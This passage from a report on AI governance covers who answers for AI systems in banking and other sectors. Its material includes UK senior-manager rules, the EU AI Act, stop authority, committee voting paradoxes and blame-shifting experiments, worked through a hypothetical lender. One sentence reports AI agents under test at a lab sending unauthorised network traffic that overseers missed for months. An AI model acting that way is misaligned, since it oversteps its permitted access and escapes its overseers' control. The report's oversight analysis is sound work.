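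SS1/23, the PRA's supervisory statement on model risk management, is a partial remedy for some banks. It took effect in 2024 and applies to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Addleshaw Goddard notes that regulators count it among the existing rules that cover AI. The PRA expects these banks to give a senior manager overall responsibility for their model risk management framework. That manager answers for how the bank identifies, tests and monitors its models, but whether a particular model should decide particular loans is still up to the business.

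In January 2026 the Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI in finance. It had heard that some senior managers struggled to assess opaque tools, and that worry about personal liability might be holding back adoption. It wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year that would include how much assurance senior managers need before they can rely on an AI system.

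TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that members of the trade body wanted clarity about cases with complex supply chains and unregulated technology providers. Some wanted the FCA to provide worked scenarios, while others wanted any clarification to address demonstrated problems. A more basic objection is that holding managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand is unduly burdensome. According to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA replied that it was reasonable to expect managers to understand these systems.

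The objection is stronger if "understand" means being able to explain why a model produced a given output, which perhaps nobody can do. A manager can still understand how often the model is wrong, which customers it tends to be wrong about, and how to turn it off. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a similar position that the FCA took later, under which senior managers need not be experts in a model's technical detail but must know enough to oversee and challenge its use.

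The FCA's board commissioned the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance published in July 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, says that no response to the review argued for changing the SMCR's model of accountability. The review valued personal accountability as a restraint on firms that might otherwise treat regulatory fines as a cost of growth, but it found the regime under strain as systems become more autonomous. It gave the example of an AI system that acts within set boundaries while people monitor it. It may be clear who is accountable for such a system, but that person could have trouble showing that they exercised meaningful control. The review did not propose changing the regime, but called for clarification of "reasonable steps".

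The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice, with 20 short case studies, on 19 October 2026. It wants senior managers to own the risks of AI in their areas from the design stage. Firms should be able to explain who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it, and their compliance, risk and audit teams should have the authority to intervene. The National Law Review reports that, in the examples of poor practice, some firms had made a version of TSB's mistake by relying on vendors' assurances without challenging or testing them. The FCA is also planning a framework for AI agents in finance.

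These examples create no new requirements. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) describes them as illustrative, and says that they don't prescribe a single model of governance and that firms must still judge what is proportionate. That falls short of the comprehensive guidance the Treasury Committee had asked for. In an opinion piece for Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, Rundle (2026) complained that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. The FCA has a fair reason for caution, because a detailed list of steps would date quickly and could become another checklist. But without one, senior managers still have to guess how much testing is enough.

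### What counts as reasonable steps

Addleshaw Goddard uses a hypothetical case to show where the uncertainty lies. A senior manager approves an AI tool that tested well in a pilot. Advisers have warned that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly because of technical limits that nobody can yet overcome, and the firm has put imperfect safeguards in place. The average decision time falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the customer gets the same result as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm.

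The firm believes there are strong arguments that this manager is not personally culpable, but calls the matter arguable under the present rules. In its guidance on its conduct rules, the FCA considers whether conduct was deliberate and whether it fell below a reasonable standard. The manager approved the tool deliberately and had been told that some failures would follow.

Much depends on facts the example leaves open, especially about the pilot. If the tool failed in 5% of cases, a pilot of 200 typical cases should have produced about ten serious failures, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 25,000. If the pilot looked clean, it was probably very small or used unusually easy cases, or the people checking it missed the failures. A manager who had asked about the pilot's size, its cases or how it was checked would be in a much better position than one who had read only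 the headline result. It would also matter how long the tool kept running after the first bad cases came in, because the duty covers the continuation of a breach as well as its occurrence.

Another possible explanation for a clean pilot is that the tool changed afterwards. Suppose the supplier of Costa's lending model begins to update it every week, and a full validation takes four weeks. By the time she receives the report on the first version, the fifth is already in use. She can't fully validate each version before it goes live, so if the law required that, she couldn't lawfully use the model. But a single validation at launch would soon be out of date.

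In the TSB case, the PRA faulted Abarca for not reassessing the supplier as new problems emerged, which suggests that the duty to take reasonable steps lasts as long as the system is in use. Costa might approve conditions for changes instead of approving each weekly version. The conditions could be a set of tests that every version must pass before release, a limit on how far its refusal rate may move, and an automatic return to the previous version if the rate moves further. She would then have to justify those conditions. She would also need notice of model updates to run the tests in time, and the FCA recommends that firms consider a contractual right to such notice.

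The weakness of this approach is that automated tests find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. A test set containing only salaried employees would have missed the fault that read self-employed applicants' income as zero. The regulator would then have to decide whether a reasonable director of lending would have made sure that the tests included the self-employed, who were 12% of her applicants. It seems a tribunal could answer that question without anyone having to explain the inside of the model. No published case under the regime has yet tested the point for AI.

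### The 2026 reforms

While the regulators were working out how the SMCR applies to AI, the government was making the regime lighter. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published in April, it confirmed a plan shared with the FCA and PRA to halve the administrative burden. The main changes are these:

| Element | Under the existing law | Under the reforms |
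|---|---|---|
| Appointing a senior manager | The regulator approves every appointment first. | For some functions the firm will assess the person and notify the regulator. |
| Deadline for the regulator's decision | Three months | Two months |
| Statement of responsibilities | An Act of Parliament requires it. | The regulators will decide in their own rules when firms need one and in what form. |
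| Certification of other staff | An Act requires annual certification. | The regulators will decide what, if anything, replaces it. |
| Breaches of conduct rules | An Act obliges firms to train staff and report disciplinary action. | The regulators will set any such duties in their rules. |

The regulators made smaller changes within their existing powers in April and July 2026. The larger changes need legislation. The government introduced the Financial Services and Markets Bill in the House of Lords in May, and it had reached committee stage by early July. Simmons & Simmons then expected it to become law by the end of the year if politics allowed. After that, the regulators would have to consult on their replacement rules.

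The reforms do not remove the duty of responsibility. A senior manager whose firm only notifies the regulator will have the same obligations as one who went through approval. Most of the 58 responses to the consultation supported the direction of the reforms, and several respondents said the annual certificate had become a formality, in which case abolishing it does little harm.

The objections concern the parts of the regime that identify people. Some respondents told HM Treasury that cutting the number of senior management functions too far could leave gaps or overload the remaining managers. Others said the statutory requirement for statements of responsibilities stops responsibilities being diluted inside firms. A minority worried that firms might make unsuitable appointments under internal pressure if the regulator no longer vetted candidates. Simmons & Simmons sees a case for moving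 the catch-all SMF18 function to notification. Abarca held that function, so the change could affect the people who run large technology programmes.

Respondents also complained about having to update statements for temporary delegations and interim cover, and some suggested keeping internal records instead. The complaint is reasonable as far as paperwork goes, but temporary cover is also when it is hardest to establish afterwards who could have stopped a system. If Daniel Webb stands in for Costa for two weeks, the regulator may not need a form, but IT operations needs to know that it should follow Webb's instruction to stop a system.

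### Duties on organisations in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act instead places its duties on organisations, mainly the provider of an AI system and, to a lesser extent, the deployer. For high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, Article 17 requires the provider to operate a quality management system. The quality management system must include an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of management and other staff.

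The framework is internal, so the provider doesn't submit a named individual for approval. The Act's fines for breaking these duties, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, fall on the organisation. The wording of Article 17 would not rule out the lender's original chart, which made the AI Governance Committee accountable for almost everything. The article applies to providers, so a bank that only buys a credit model does not have to draw up this framework. As a deployer, the bank has other duties, such as keeping logs and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

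It makes sense to regulate organisations rather than individuals, because a company can't resign and usually has more money than its employees. The Act also has to apply to providers of every size, in countries with very different company and employment law. It ensures that there is a company to fine, but lets each company choose whether anyone inside it must explain the decision.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

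### Two roles from the public sector

Some public bodies name people responsible for particular systems under simpler rules than the SMCR. In England, two NHS safety standards cover health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Each requires a clinical safety officer, a suitably experienced clinician with current professional registration. For an AI tool that summarises consultations, the officer would oversee a log of hazards, such as the tool leaving out an allergy, and approve a safety case, which is the argument that the remaining risks are acceptable.

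Because the officer is a registered professional, a regulator outside the hospital can call on them to explain themselves and can end their career. Most corporate AI roles lack this outside check, which means the officer can't easily sign off a bad safety case just because a manager wants the tool. The manufacturer and the hospital each need an officer, so there is a named person on both sides of the purchase. Approving a safety case is separate from deciding to use the tool. If a hospital's executives make that decision and the officer can't suspend the tool afterwards, the officer answers for the quality of the safety work and the executives should answer for the deployment.

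The Australian government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, whose second version took effect in December 2025, comes closer to naming the person who makes the decision. It requires federal agencies to designate accountable officials, who answer for how the agency carries out the policy as a whole. Agencies must also assign accountable use case owners for individual uses of AI within the policy's scope and keep an internal register.

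For the council's benefits system, an investigator would find the owner of that use directly in an Australian-style register. The Australian policy has no equivalent of a personal fine from an outside regulator, so the consequences for an owner who can't justify a decision depend on the agency and the ordinary rules of public employment. The owner could also be a project manager who maintains the register entry but cannot stop the system, so an agency would have to check separately whether the owner has that power.

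### Whether naming people changes conduct

In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the SMCR, the large majority of surveyed firms said the regime had improved behaviour. The firms were describing themselves to their own supervisor, which gave them a reason to be positive. There was no comparison group, and British banks in those years were also under pressure from large fines, new capital rules and public anger. The survey is decent evidence that senior people noticed the regime and changed how they recorded their responsibilities, but poor evidence that they made better decisions.

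Complaints about the regime may be more informative, since firms that complain have no interest in exaggerating its good effects. Several told HM Treasury that individual accountability deters international candidates, particularly Americans, from taking senior jobs in Britain. These firms wanted lighter rules and may have overstated the problem, but a regime that nobody took seriously would be unlikely to put people off. Their reports don't show whether it deters careless managers or only cautious ones.

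Enforcement figures are even harder to interpret. Macfarlanes cites an FCA response to a freedom of information request, which listed 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022 and another 16 into other individuals under the regime. The firm expected more fines within one to two years. An open investigation is not a finding of fault, and there have been few published penalties. In 2018 the regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but that penalty was for his own misconduct and had little to do with his responsibility for a business area. The small number of penalties could mean that managers are behaving well, that regulators find cases hard to prove, or that regulators seldom pursue them.

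The United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It requires chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify their company's financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the certification is wilful.

The early studies looked at share prices, on the theory that investors would value a signature if it made the accounts more trustworthy. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem, in *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (2007), found that the market barely reacted to the first round of certifications. But Beverly Hirtle, in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (2006), found that the shares of certifying banks rose. Banks are hard for outsiders to assess,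 so investors may have learned more from a signature there. Both studies measured investors' beliefs, so they don't show whether certification changed what executives did.

Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys examined conduct more directly in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008). Executives can raise reported profits by adjusting accounting estimates, for instance by assuming that fewer customers will default, or by changing the business itself, for instance by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. After 2002 the first practice declined and the second increased. The study can't isolate the effect of the signature, because the Act also tightened auditing and internal controls, and Enron's collapse had caused widespread alarm. But the pattern is consistent with executives becoming more careful about what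 they had to certify and changing the business to reach the same profit instead.

The same could happen with AI. If Costa had to answer for her lending model's error rate, she could lower it by sending every difficult application to the underwriters. Those applicants would wait weeks, and nobody would count the underwriters' mistakes.

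## Choosing the accountable person and giving them authority

Regulators can require a firm to name someone accountable for an AI system, but the firm chooses that person and decides what authority they have. The lender's new chart names Maria Costa, the director of lending, and authorizes her to switch the model off. She needs several other things before she can answer for the model, and the chart does not guarantee any of them.

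### What the person needs

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, warns that an approver in name only creates an illusion of accountability, and says the human needs information, time, authority and competence. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, give a similar list for the companies that build the most advanced models, with independence in place of competence. Neither list comes from comparing accountable people who succeeded with those who failed, but readers can check each item by asking what the person could do without it.

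Without stop authority, Costa would have to persuade someone else to act while the model kept refusing people. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often harmful systems keep running. Perez had two language models classify public reports of AI incidents and settled most of their disagreements by fixed rules. In 972 of 1,213 incidents, nothing stopped the system before the harm was done. In 632 of those 972, a stop was possible but absent, and in 506 of the 632, what was missing was legal or institutional authority, not technology.

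The figure of 506 is weaker evidence for giving managers the authority to stop a system than it looks. "Authority" here includes the powers of courts and regulators, so the figure doesn't measure how many companies lacked an insider who could stop the system. Perez also counted deepfakes spread through online platforms as cases of missing legal authority, which raises the figure. For systems that act with little supervision, the pattern reverses, and technology was the missing element in 30 of 35 cases.

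In the other 340 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. The data don't show why. A person with the power to stop a system may not know it is failing, may not understand the warning, or may find stopping it too expensive.

The expense depends partly on whether Costa can also change the model or pay for changes. Suppose the model treats one group of customers slightly worse than the rest, and the repair costs £150,000 that she cannot approve. She can leave the model running, or stop it and send about 330 applications a day to underwriters who cannot handle that many. She will probably leave it running. If she controlled a budget, she could pay the supplier for the repair or hire enough underwriters to cope while the model is stopped.

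An accountable person who lacks information will learn about faults from complaints, after the harm is done. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar delay at OpenAI, where engineers in May 2026 saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under test but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Authority to stop a system would have been of little use in those two months, because nobody yet understood what needed stopping.

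Information doesn't help someone who cannot interpret it. A fault might affect only applicants on parental leave, who make up 1% of the total. If the model got every one of them wrong, it would misjudge about 1,200 people a year, but its overall accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point, which could pass for normal variation in a monthly report. A director who didn't know to ask for results by group would accept the report in good faith. A director without time might sign it unread, and her signature wouldn't show that she hadn't read it.

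If no forum can impose consequences, Costa may still do the job conscientiously, but nothing offsets the pressure to meet her lending targets when a warning conflicts with them. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "the name is decoration" if the record of a decision can change nothing.

These arrangements all lapse when Costa changes jobs, unless someone takes them over on a known date. If she leaves on 31 March and her successor starts on 1 May, the model makes about 9,900 decisions in April with nobody answering for it. The lender has to record that Daniel Webb, who already covers for her, takes over on 1 April and hands over on 1 May. At each change, the lender should give the incoming person the conditions of approval and a list of known faults, and tell IT operations whose instructions to follow. The new person must also be free to suspend the model, or they will be answering for a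 decision they did not make and cannot undo.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving each AI agent a named owner and an expiry date, after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. A lender could apply the same rule to approvals. Costa's approval would then expire 60 days after her departure unless her successor renewed it. But a forgotten renewal could shut down lending, so her manager would need a warning well before the deadline.

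### The tracing condition

Meaningful human control, the remedy that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci proposed for responsibility gaps, began as an idea in the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave it two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition is about people. Among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, at least one person must meet both of these requirements:

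1. They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
2. They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of how the system affects the world and the role they hold.

The name comes from arguments about moral responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink before driving. Similarly, Costa is not present when the model refuses someone, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to let it make refusals.

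The same individual has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody intends misuse, but a responsibility gap still exists. The lender's original chart allowed the same split, since the data scientists could leave the decision to the AI Governance Committee, which approved the model before seeing the validation report.

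Here is how the lender's candidates might compare:

| Candidate | Understands the model and its effects? | Expects to be held responsible for them? | Can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's lead engineer | Knows the model, but not the lender's customers | No, regards the lender as the decision-maker | Only if the lender asks |
| Lender's head of data science | Yes | Not under the original chart | No |
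| Chair of the AI Governance Committee | In outline | No, says her job is to run the meetings | No |
| Owen Price, head of underwriting | Sees its mistakes in disputed cases | Only for the reviews | No |
| Chief executive | Very little | Yes, in a general way | Yes |
| Maria Costa, director of lending | Yes, once the data scientists have briefed her | Yes, her job terms say so | Yes |

The tracing condition doesn't cover stop authority, which is the last column. If the lender told its head of data science that he would be held responsible for the model, he would meet the condition but still be unable to stop anything. An accountable person should therefore meet the tracing condition and also have stop authority.

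The phrase "in a position to understand" arguably also covers a chief executive who could have asked for a briefing and never did. This looser reading is useful after a failure, because executives can't excuse themselves by saying they never opened the report. But it is too loose a standard for approving a launch, when the lender should insist that the person approving the model actually understands how it fails.

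Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, not just someone to blame. They add that a strict legal duty may not be enough if the person lacks the training and experience to feel that the system's actions are their own. Having Costa read twenty refused applications every month may therefore do more than a clause in her contract.

### How senior the person should be

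Engineers usually know a system well but have little power over it, while executives have the opposite problem. In *Artificial Intelligence on Trial*, Frimpong (2025) gives the example of a data scientist who finds bias in the training data but needs a manager or executive to authorise the expensive retraining. The manager may also approve a system without understanding its risks. Frimpong proposes a role that combines authority with accountability, but this leaves open who should fill it.

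It is usually easier to teach someone about a system than to give them power over it. The data scientists can teach Costa in a few afternoons how the model tends to fail, but teaching can't give a data scientist control over the lending budget. So it makes sense to start with the people who have the power to stop, change and fund the system, and choose the most junior of them, who will probably have the fewest other duties. At the lender, this is Costa. Engineers can still have authority to stop the system in an emergency.

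An accountable person who is more senior than necessary has less time for each system. An executive who answers for 300 AI systems and works 1,700 hours a year has 5 hours and 40 minutes for each, if they do nothing else. If AI takes up a tenth of their working time, each system gets 34 minutes a year.

Concentrating on the important systems helps a little. If 16% of the 300 systems are highly material, the share British financial firms reported in 2024, that makes 48. An executive who spends a tenth of the year on those 48 has about three and a half hours for each and none for the other 252.

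An organisation can also calculate how many accountable people it needs from the work involved. Suppose that answering properly for an important system takes 40 hours a year: eight hours to approve it, four quarterly reviews of five hours each, and twelve hours for updates and incidents. This is a guess, which an organisation should replace with its own figure. A director who can spare a fifth of the year, or 340 hours, could answer for eight such systems, so 48 systems would need six directors. LSI's *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), an article from a London business school, argues that ten small models can create more operational risk than one large one, because each brings its own changes and data problems. The article gives no data for this, but its argument is a reason not to assume that small systems take no time.

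The organisation can assign owners at three levels:

| One person answers for | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each system | They have time to know it well. | They may be too junior to fund changes, and faults between systems have no owner. |
| Each business process, such as lending | They control the purpose, the budget and the staff, and see what happens to customers. | They may have many systems, and several processes may share one tool. |
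| The whole organisation | They can set common rules and settle disputes. | They have minutes for each system. |

Faults between systems are easy to overlook. Suppose one AI system reads payslips and another decides on loans. The payslip reader records an applicant's monthly income as her annual income, and the lending model refuses her. The owner of the payslip reader can say that its error rate is within the agreed limit, and the owner of the lending model can say that it worked correctly on the figures it received. If one person owns the whole lending process, that person has to explain the refusal.

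For most uses, the business process is therefore the best level for assigning accountability. LSI suggests that central standards for things like privacy and model risk can coexist with local decisions. Under that arrangement, an executive for the whole organisation would answer for the standards but not for each use. If every department uses the same AI assistant, one person should answer for choosing and configuring it, and each process owner should answer for how their department uses it. The person responsible for the tool can withdraw it everywhere, and a process owner can withdraw it from their own department.

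### One owner or many

In *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, an article for the consultancy Crowe, Minard and Mellendorf (2026) call the idea of a single owner misguided and distributed accountability "the only workable model". They argue that the risk changes with the use, the data and the decision that a system feeds into, so no single department can control all of it. Failures, they say, usually come from a handoff that everyone thought someone else was handling. They would make the business unit answer for performance and appropriate use, the technology team for monitoring, compliance or legal staff for fairness reviews, and the risk team for tracking incidents.

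Frimpong wants an "Ultimate AI Accountability Owner" who approves a system, oversees it and bears final accountability for its outcomes. This conflicts less with Minard and Mellendorf's view than it seems to, because they mainly object to handing all AI risk to one department, such as IT or compliance. In Frimpong's examples, the head of human resources would own a hiring system and the chief medical officer a diagnostic one, which is close to having an owner for each business process. Minard and Mellendorf also insist on deciding in advance "who can stop what and under what conditions".

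Neither proposal has much evidence behind it. Frimpong's paper is not peer-reviewed and only suggests studies that might test the role, while Crowe sells advice on AI governance.

The remaining disagreement is about who answers for the result as a whole. After the update that made the lender's model read self-employed applicants' income as zero, teams under a distributed arrangement might each defend their own part. The technology team might say that its alarms never sounded, and the risk team might say that it logged every complaint. Everyone could have done their own job, as with the three lines model, and the board would still have nobody to explain why the model was fit to keep running.

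*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, accepts that several parties may share responsibility, but says their shares should be explicit and settled before deployment so that joint involvement doesn't become an "accountability vacuum". Explicit shares would deal with many of the handoffs that worry Minard and Mellendorf, but they wouldn't make anyone answer for the whole.

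The obvious compromise is one accountable person with many contributors, each of whom answers to that person for their own part. This works well when contributors disagree. If compliance wants to suspend the model and the sales team doesn't, Costa decides and later explains her decision. It also works when a contributor fails. If the credit analysts notice a jump in refusals and don't report it for a week, they answer to Costa for the delay. She can tell the board risk committee that nobody told her, but she must also answer for a monitoring arrangement that allowed this.

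The compromise works badly when Costa has a reason to dismiss warnings, such as a bonus that depends on the volume of loans, because every objection ends up on her desk. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the decision challenged before it is made, by someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on it going ahead. They point to rocket launches, where each station is asked in turn and one "no-go" holds the launch.

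The lender could follow this example by also giving its chief risk officer the authority to stop the model. Costa would still decide whether to approve the model, but the risk officer could act on a warning that Costa had dismissed. If the risk officer suspended the model, the board risk committee would decide whether to restart it, so that Costa could not immediately reverse the suspension. The risk officer's silence would not count as approval, so Costa could not again say that the risk team had cleared the model. Few people should have this power, since, as Minard and Mellendorf warn, governance becomes "the ultimate blocker" if everyone can say stop.

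### Scapegoats, and when the organisation should answer too

Naming one accountable person may give an organisation a scapegoat. Suppose the board tells Costa to decide 90% of applications within an hour, and the finance director refuses her request for £400,000 to test the supplier's updates before they go live. An untested update then fails. Dismissing Costa would be quick and might satisfy the newspapers, but it would leave the budget and the target unchanged. More junior staff face a related danger, the moral crumple zone, in which the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failures.

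Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that recording a name is meant to keep committees from obscuring who made a decision, not to blame one person for a whole institution's failure. They want reviewers to judge the decision rather than its outcome, by asking whether the person disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and refrained from punishing critics. The person could then use the record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, much as British senior managers are supposed to be able to do under the "reasonable steps" test. They also warn that judging people by outcomes rewards a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

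Under this approach, Costa answers for continuing to run the model without the tests she had said it needed. The finance director answers for refusing the money, and the board for the one-hour target. This follows from Davies's principle that people are accountable for what they can change. If Costa made her request in writing and the finance director had to reply in writing, the record would protect her by showing that other people refused the money and set the target.

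The reply has limits. The board risk committee would be a poor judge of a target that the board had set, so in a case like this the forum should include an outsider, such as a regulator or an independent reviewer. Costa also needs to be able to stop the model without ruining her career. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this protection to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without being punished. An executive is unlikely to use her authority to stop a profitable system if she knows that the last person who did so lost their job.

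Frimpong concedes that fear of liability may deter qualified people from taking the role, and asks regulators to protect organisations that make good-faith efforts. Some protection seems sensible, but if it covered every honest mistake, however careless, the forum could no longer impose consequences.

The organisation should answer alongside the person in at least three situations. It should always answer for compensation, because the people wrongly refused loans may be owed more than Costa could pay. It should answer when it withheld something the role required, such as time or money, because otherwise it would be punishing her for a failure it helped cause. It should also answer when the same failure appears under several owners. If the heads of lending, insurance and debt collection all deploy untested updates, the cause is probably a shared budget or rule, and replacing one of them won't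 remove it.

When the organisation answers, it still has to send someone who made the decision being questioned. If the problem was not spending the £400,000 on tests, that person is the finance director. If the lender only said that it "takes full responsibility", the board, the regulator and the refused applicants would have nobody to ask why it didn't pay for them.

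## Using committees and documents without replacing the decision-maker

When the lender made Maria Costa accountable for its lending model, the AI Governance Committee lost the final say but kept its job of examining the model. Costa knows lending, but a lawyer on the committee may notice that the model uses postcodes in a way that could discriminate by race, and a data scientist may notice that the test data came from a year with unusually few defaults. If the sales team wants to launch in March and compliance wants to wait, Costa can hear them answer each other at a meeting. Waiting for the next meeting is useful before a launch because it gives a manager in a hurry time to reconsider, but it is harmful when a model is already failing.

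A committee can provide these benefits without making the decision, and when the committee decides, it can become hard to say who made the decision or why.

### Approving what every member opposes

In the discursive dilemma described earlier, a committee approved a system that two of its three members would have refused. Adding a third question makes the result worse. Suppose the members vote separately on whether a system is safe, lawful and useful, and the system goes ahead if it passes all three votes.

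| | Safe? | Lawful? | Useful? | Would deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | no | yes | yes | no |
| Member B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each question passes by two votes to one, so the committee approves a system that all three members oppose. If it voted only on whether to deploy, it would refuse unanimously. But if the supplier asked why, the committee couldn't give a reason that most members accept, because most think the system is safe, most think it is lawful and most think it is useful.

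List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that better voting rules can't remove the problem entirely. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, treat all members equally, and settle every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. No such procedure always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements. A committee can avoid the problem by giving up one of these requirements. It can derive the decision from the votes on the conditions, or vote only on the decision. It can also stop treating members equally and let one person decide, since one person can be expected to hold consistent views.

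The problem can arise often. If each of three members independently answers "yes" to each question 80% of the time, all three conditions pass in about one case in five even though most members would refuse the system. Everyone would refuse, as in the table's extreme case, about 1.3% of the time. Real members read the same reports and persuade one another, so their answers are not independent and the true rates are probably lower.

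A chair can detect the problem with little effort by asking each member, after the votes on the conditions, whether they would deploy the system. If the answers conflict with the votes, the committee has more to discuss. The question doesn't settle who will answer for the result.

### How delegating a decision shifts punishment

A manager who hands a decision to someone else may escape punishment for it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this in *Shifting the Blame* with students in Zurich, who played in groups of four for real money. One player, the dictator, could choose either a fair split of 20 points, which gave everyone 5, or an unfair one, which gave 9 each to the dictator and a second player and 1 each to the two recipients. The dictator could instead delegate the choice to the second player, who couldn't refuse it.

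One of the recipients could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players. The recipients stated in advance how many points they would take in each situation, so they always knew who had made the choice. In a variant of the game, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the second player |
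|---|---|---|
| Main game: the dictator chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Main game: the dictator delegated and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Die variant: the dictator chose it | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Die variant: the dictator delegated and the die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person reduced the dictator's punishment by about 70%, but that punishment moved to the second player, so the two together lost about as much as before. Delegating to the die reduced the dictator's punishment by only about a third, but some of the punishment disappeared, much as it does in an accountability sink, and the two players' combined losses fell by about a quarter.

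The dictators seem to have expected this. The share who delegated was 17% when recipients could not punish anyone and 56% when recipients could. Dictators who delegated also earned the most, averaging 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for those who chose the fair split and 4.73 for those who chose the unfair one. When other students played ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and the recipients did not learn to punish it more heavily.

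A follow-up experiment, *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013), found that dictators could shift blame even to someone who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. A committee is in a similar position if management asks it whether to launch in March or April, but not whether to launch at all.

The participants in both experiments were students playing for small sums, and the delegate was always one person. Neither experiment shows how recipients would have divided punishment among the members of a committee, each of whom would have had a partial excuse.

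The recipients mostly spared the dictators even though they knew who had delegated. A clear record may therefore not be enough, and the lender's board risk committee might go easy on Costa because another body had voted for the model. Bartling and Fischbacher's measure of responsibility, which is based on how much each player's action raised the chance of the unfair split, suggests one reason. About 39% of groups in the main game ended with the unfair split, and second players chose it 40% of the time when the decision was theirs, so delegating hardly changed the chance of that outcome. With those figures, the dictator would bear about 2% of the responsibility, but recipients gave dictators about a quarter of the punishment.

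A forum shouldn't rely on this measure alone, because it almost excuses anyone who passes a decision to a person no worse than average. The dictator could have guaranteed the fair split. Similarly, if Costa could have made a decision herself, the board risk committee should ask why she left it to others.

### Recording one person's decision

The repair is to let the committee advise and have a named person decide. The minute should then record what that person decided, any advice they rejected, who dissented, what conditions apply and when the approval expires. The lender's original minute had almost none of this:

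> The committee discussed the lending model. Members raised concerns about the test data. Approved subject to satisfactory validation.

Nobody reading it can tell who approved the model, which version they approved, who was concerned or who would judge whether the validation was satisfactory. Under the new chart, the minute for a later version might read:

> Maria Costa, director of lending, approved version 3.2 of the lending model for personal loans of up to £15,000, starting on 1 June. The AI Governance Committee had advised her, by five votes to three, to wait six weeks for the full test on self-employed applicants. She rejected this advice because version 3.1 sometimes misses existing debts. The credit analysts estimate that it approves about 15 people a week who cannot afford their loans. Owen Price, head of underwriting, dissented because he expects version 3.2 to misread income from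 tax returns. He would keep version 3.1 and have underwriters look for missed debts. Until Costa accepts the test results, an underwriter will check every self-employed applicant whom the model refuses. IT operations will restore version 3.1 if refusals in any employment group rise by more than five percentage points in a week. The approval ends on 30 November, and Costa will decide by 31 October whether to renew it.

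The board risk committee may think this decision was wrong, but it knows whom to ask and what to ask about. If version 3.2 does misread tax returns, Costa can't say nobody warned her. She can still argue that 15 unaffordable loans a week were worse, and the board can check the estimate she relied on.

The condition about self-employed applicants would also have caught the earlier fault, in which the model read their income as zero. About 40 self-employed people apply each day. If the model normally refuses a third of them, underwriters would expect to check about 13 cases a day. With the fault, they would probably have received around 40 on the first day, all showing an income of zero.

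Recording dissent may lead members to speak less freely, or to object to everything to protect themselves. The secretary can discourage routine objections by asking dissenters to state what they would do instead, as Price did. A well-written minute can also hide a weak decision-maker. If Costa has accepted the committee's advice 40 times out of 40, the advice may have been excellent, or she may be signing whatever the committee sends her. Her reasons should help show which, since someone who only signs will tend to repeat the committee's wording.

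### When a group should decide

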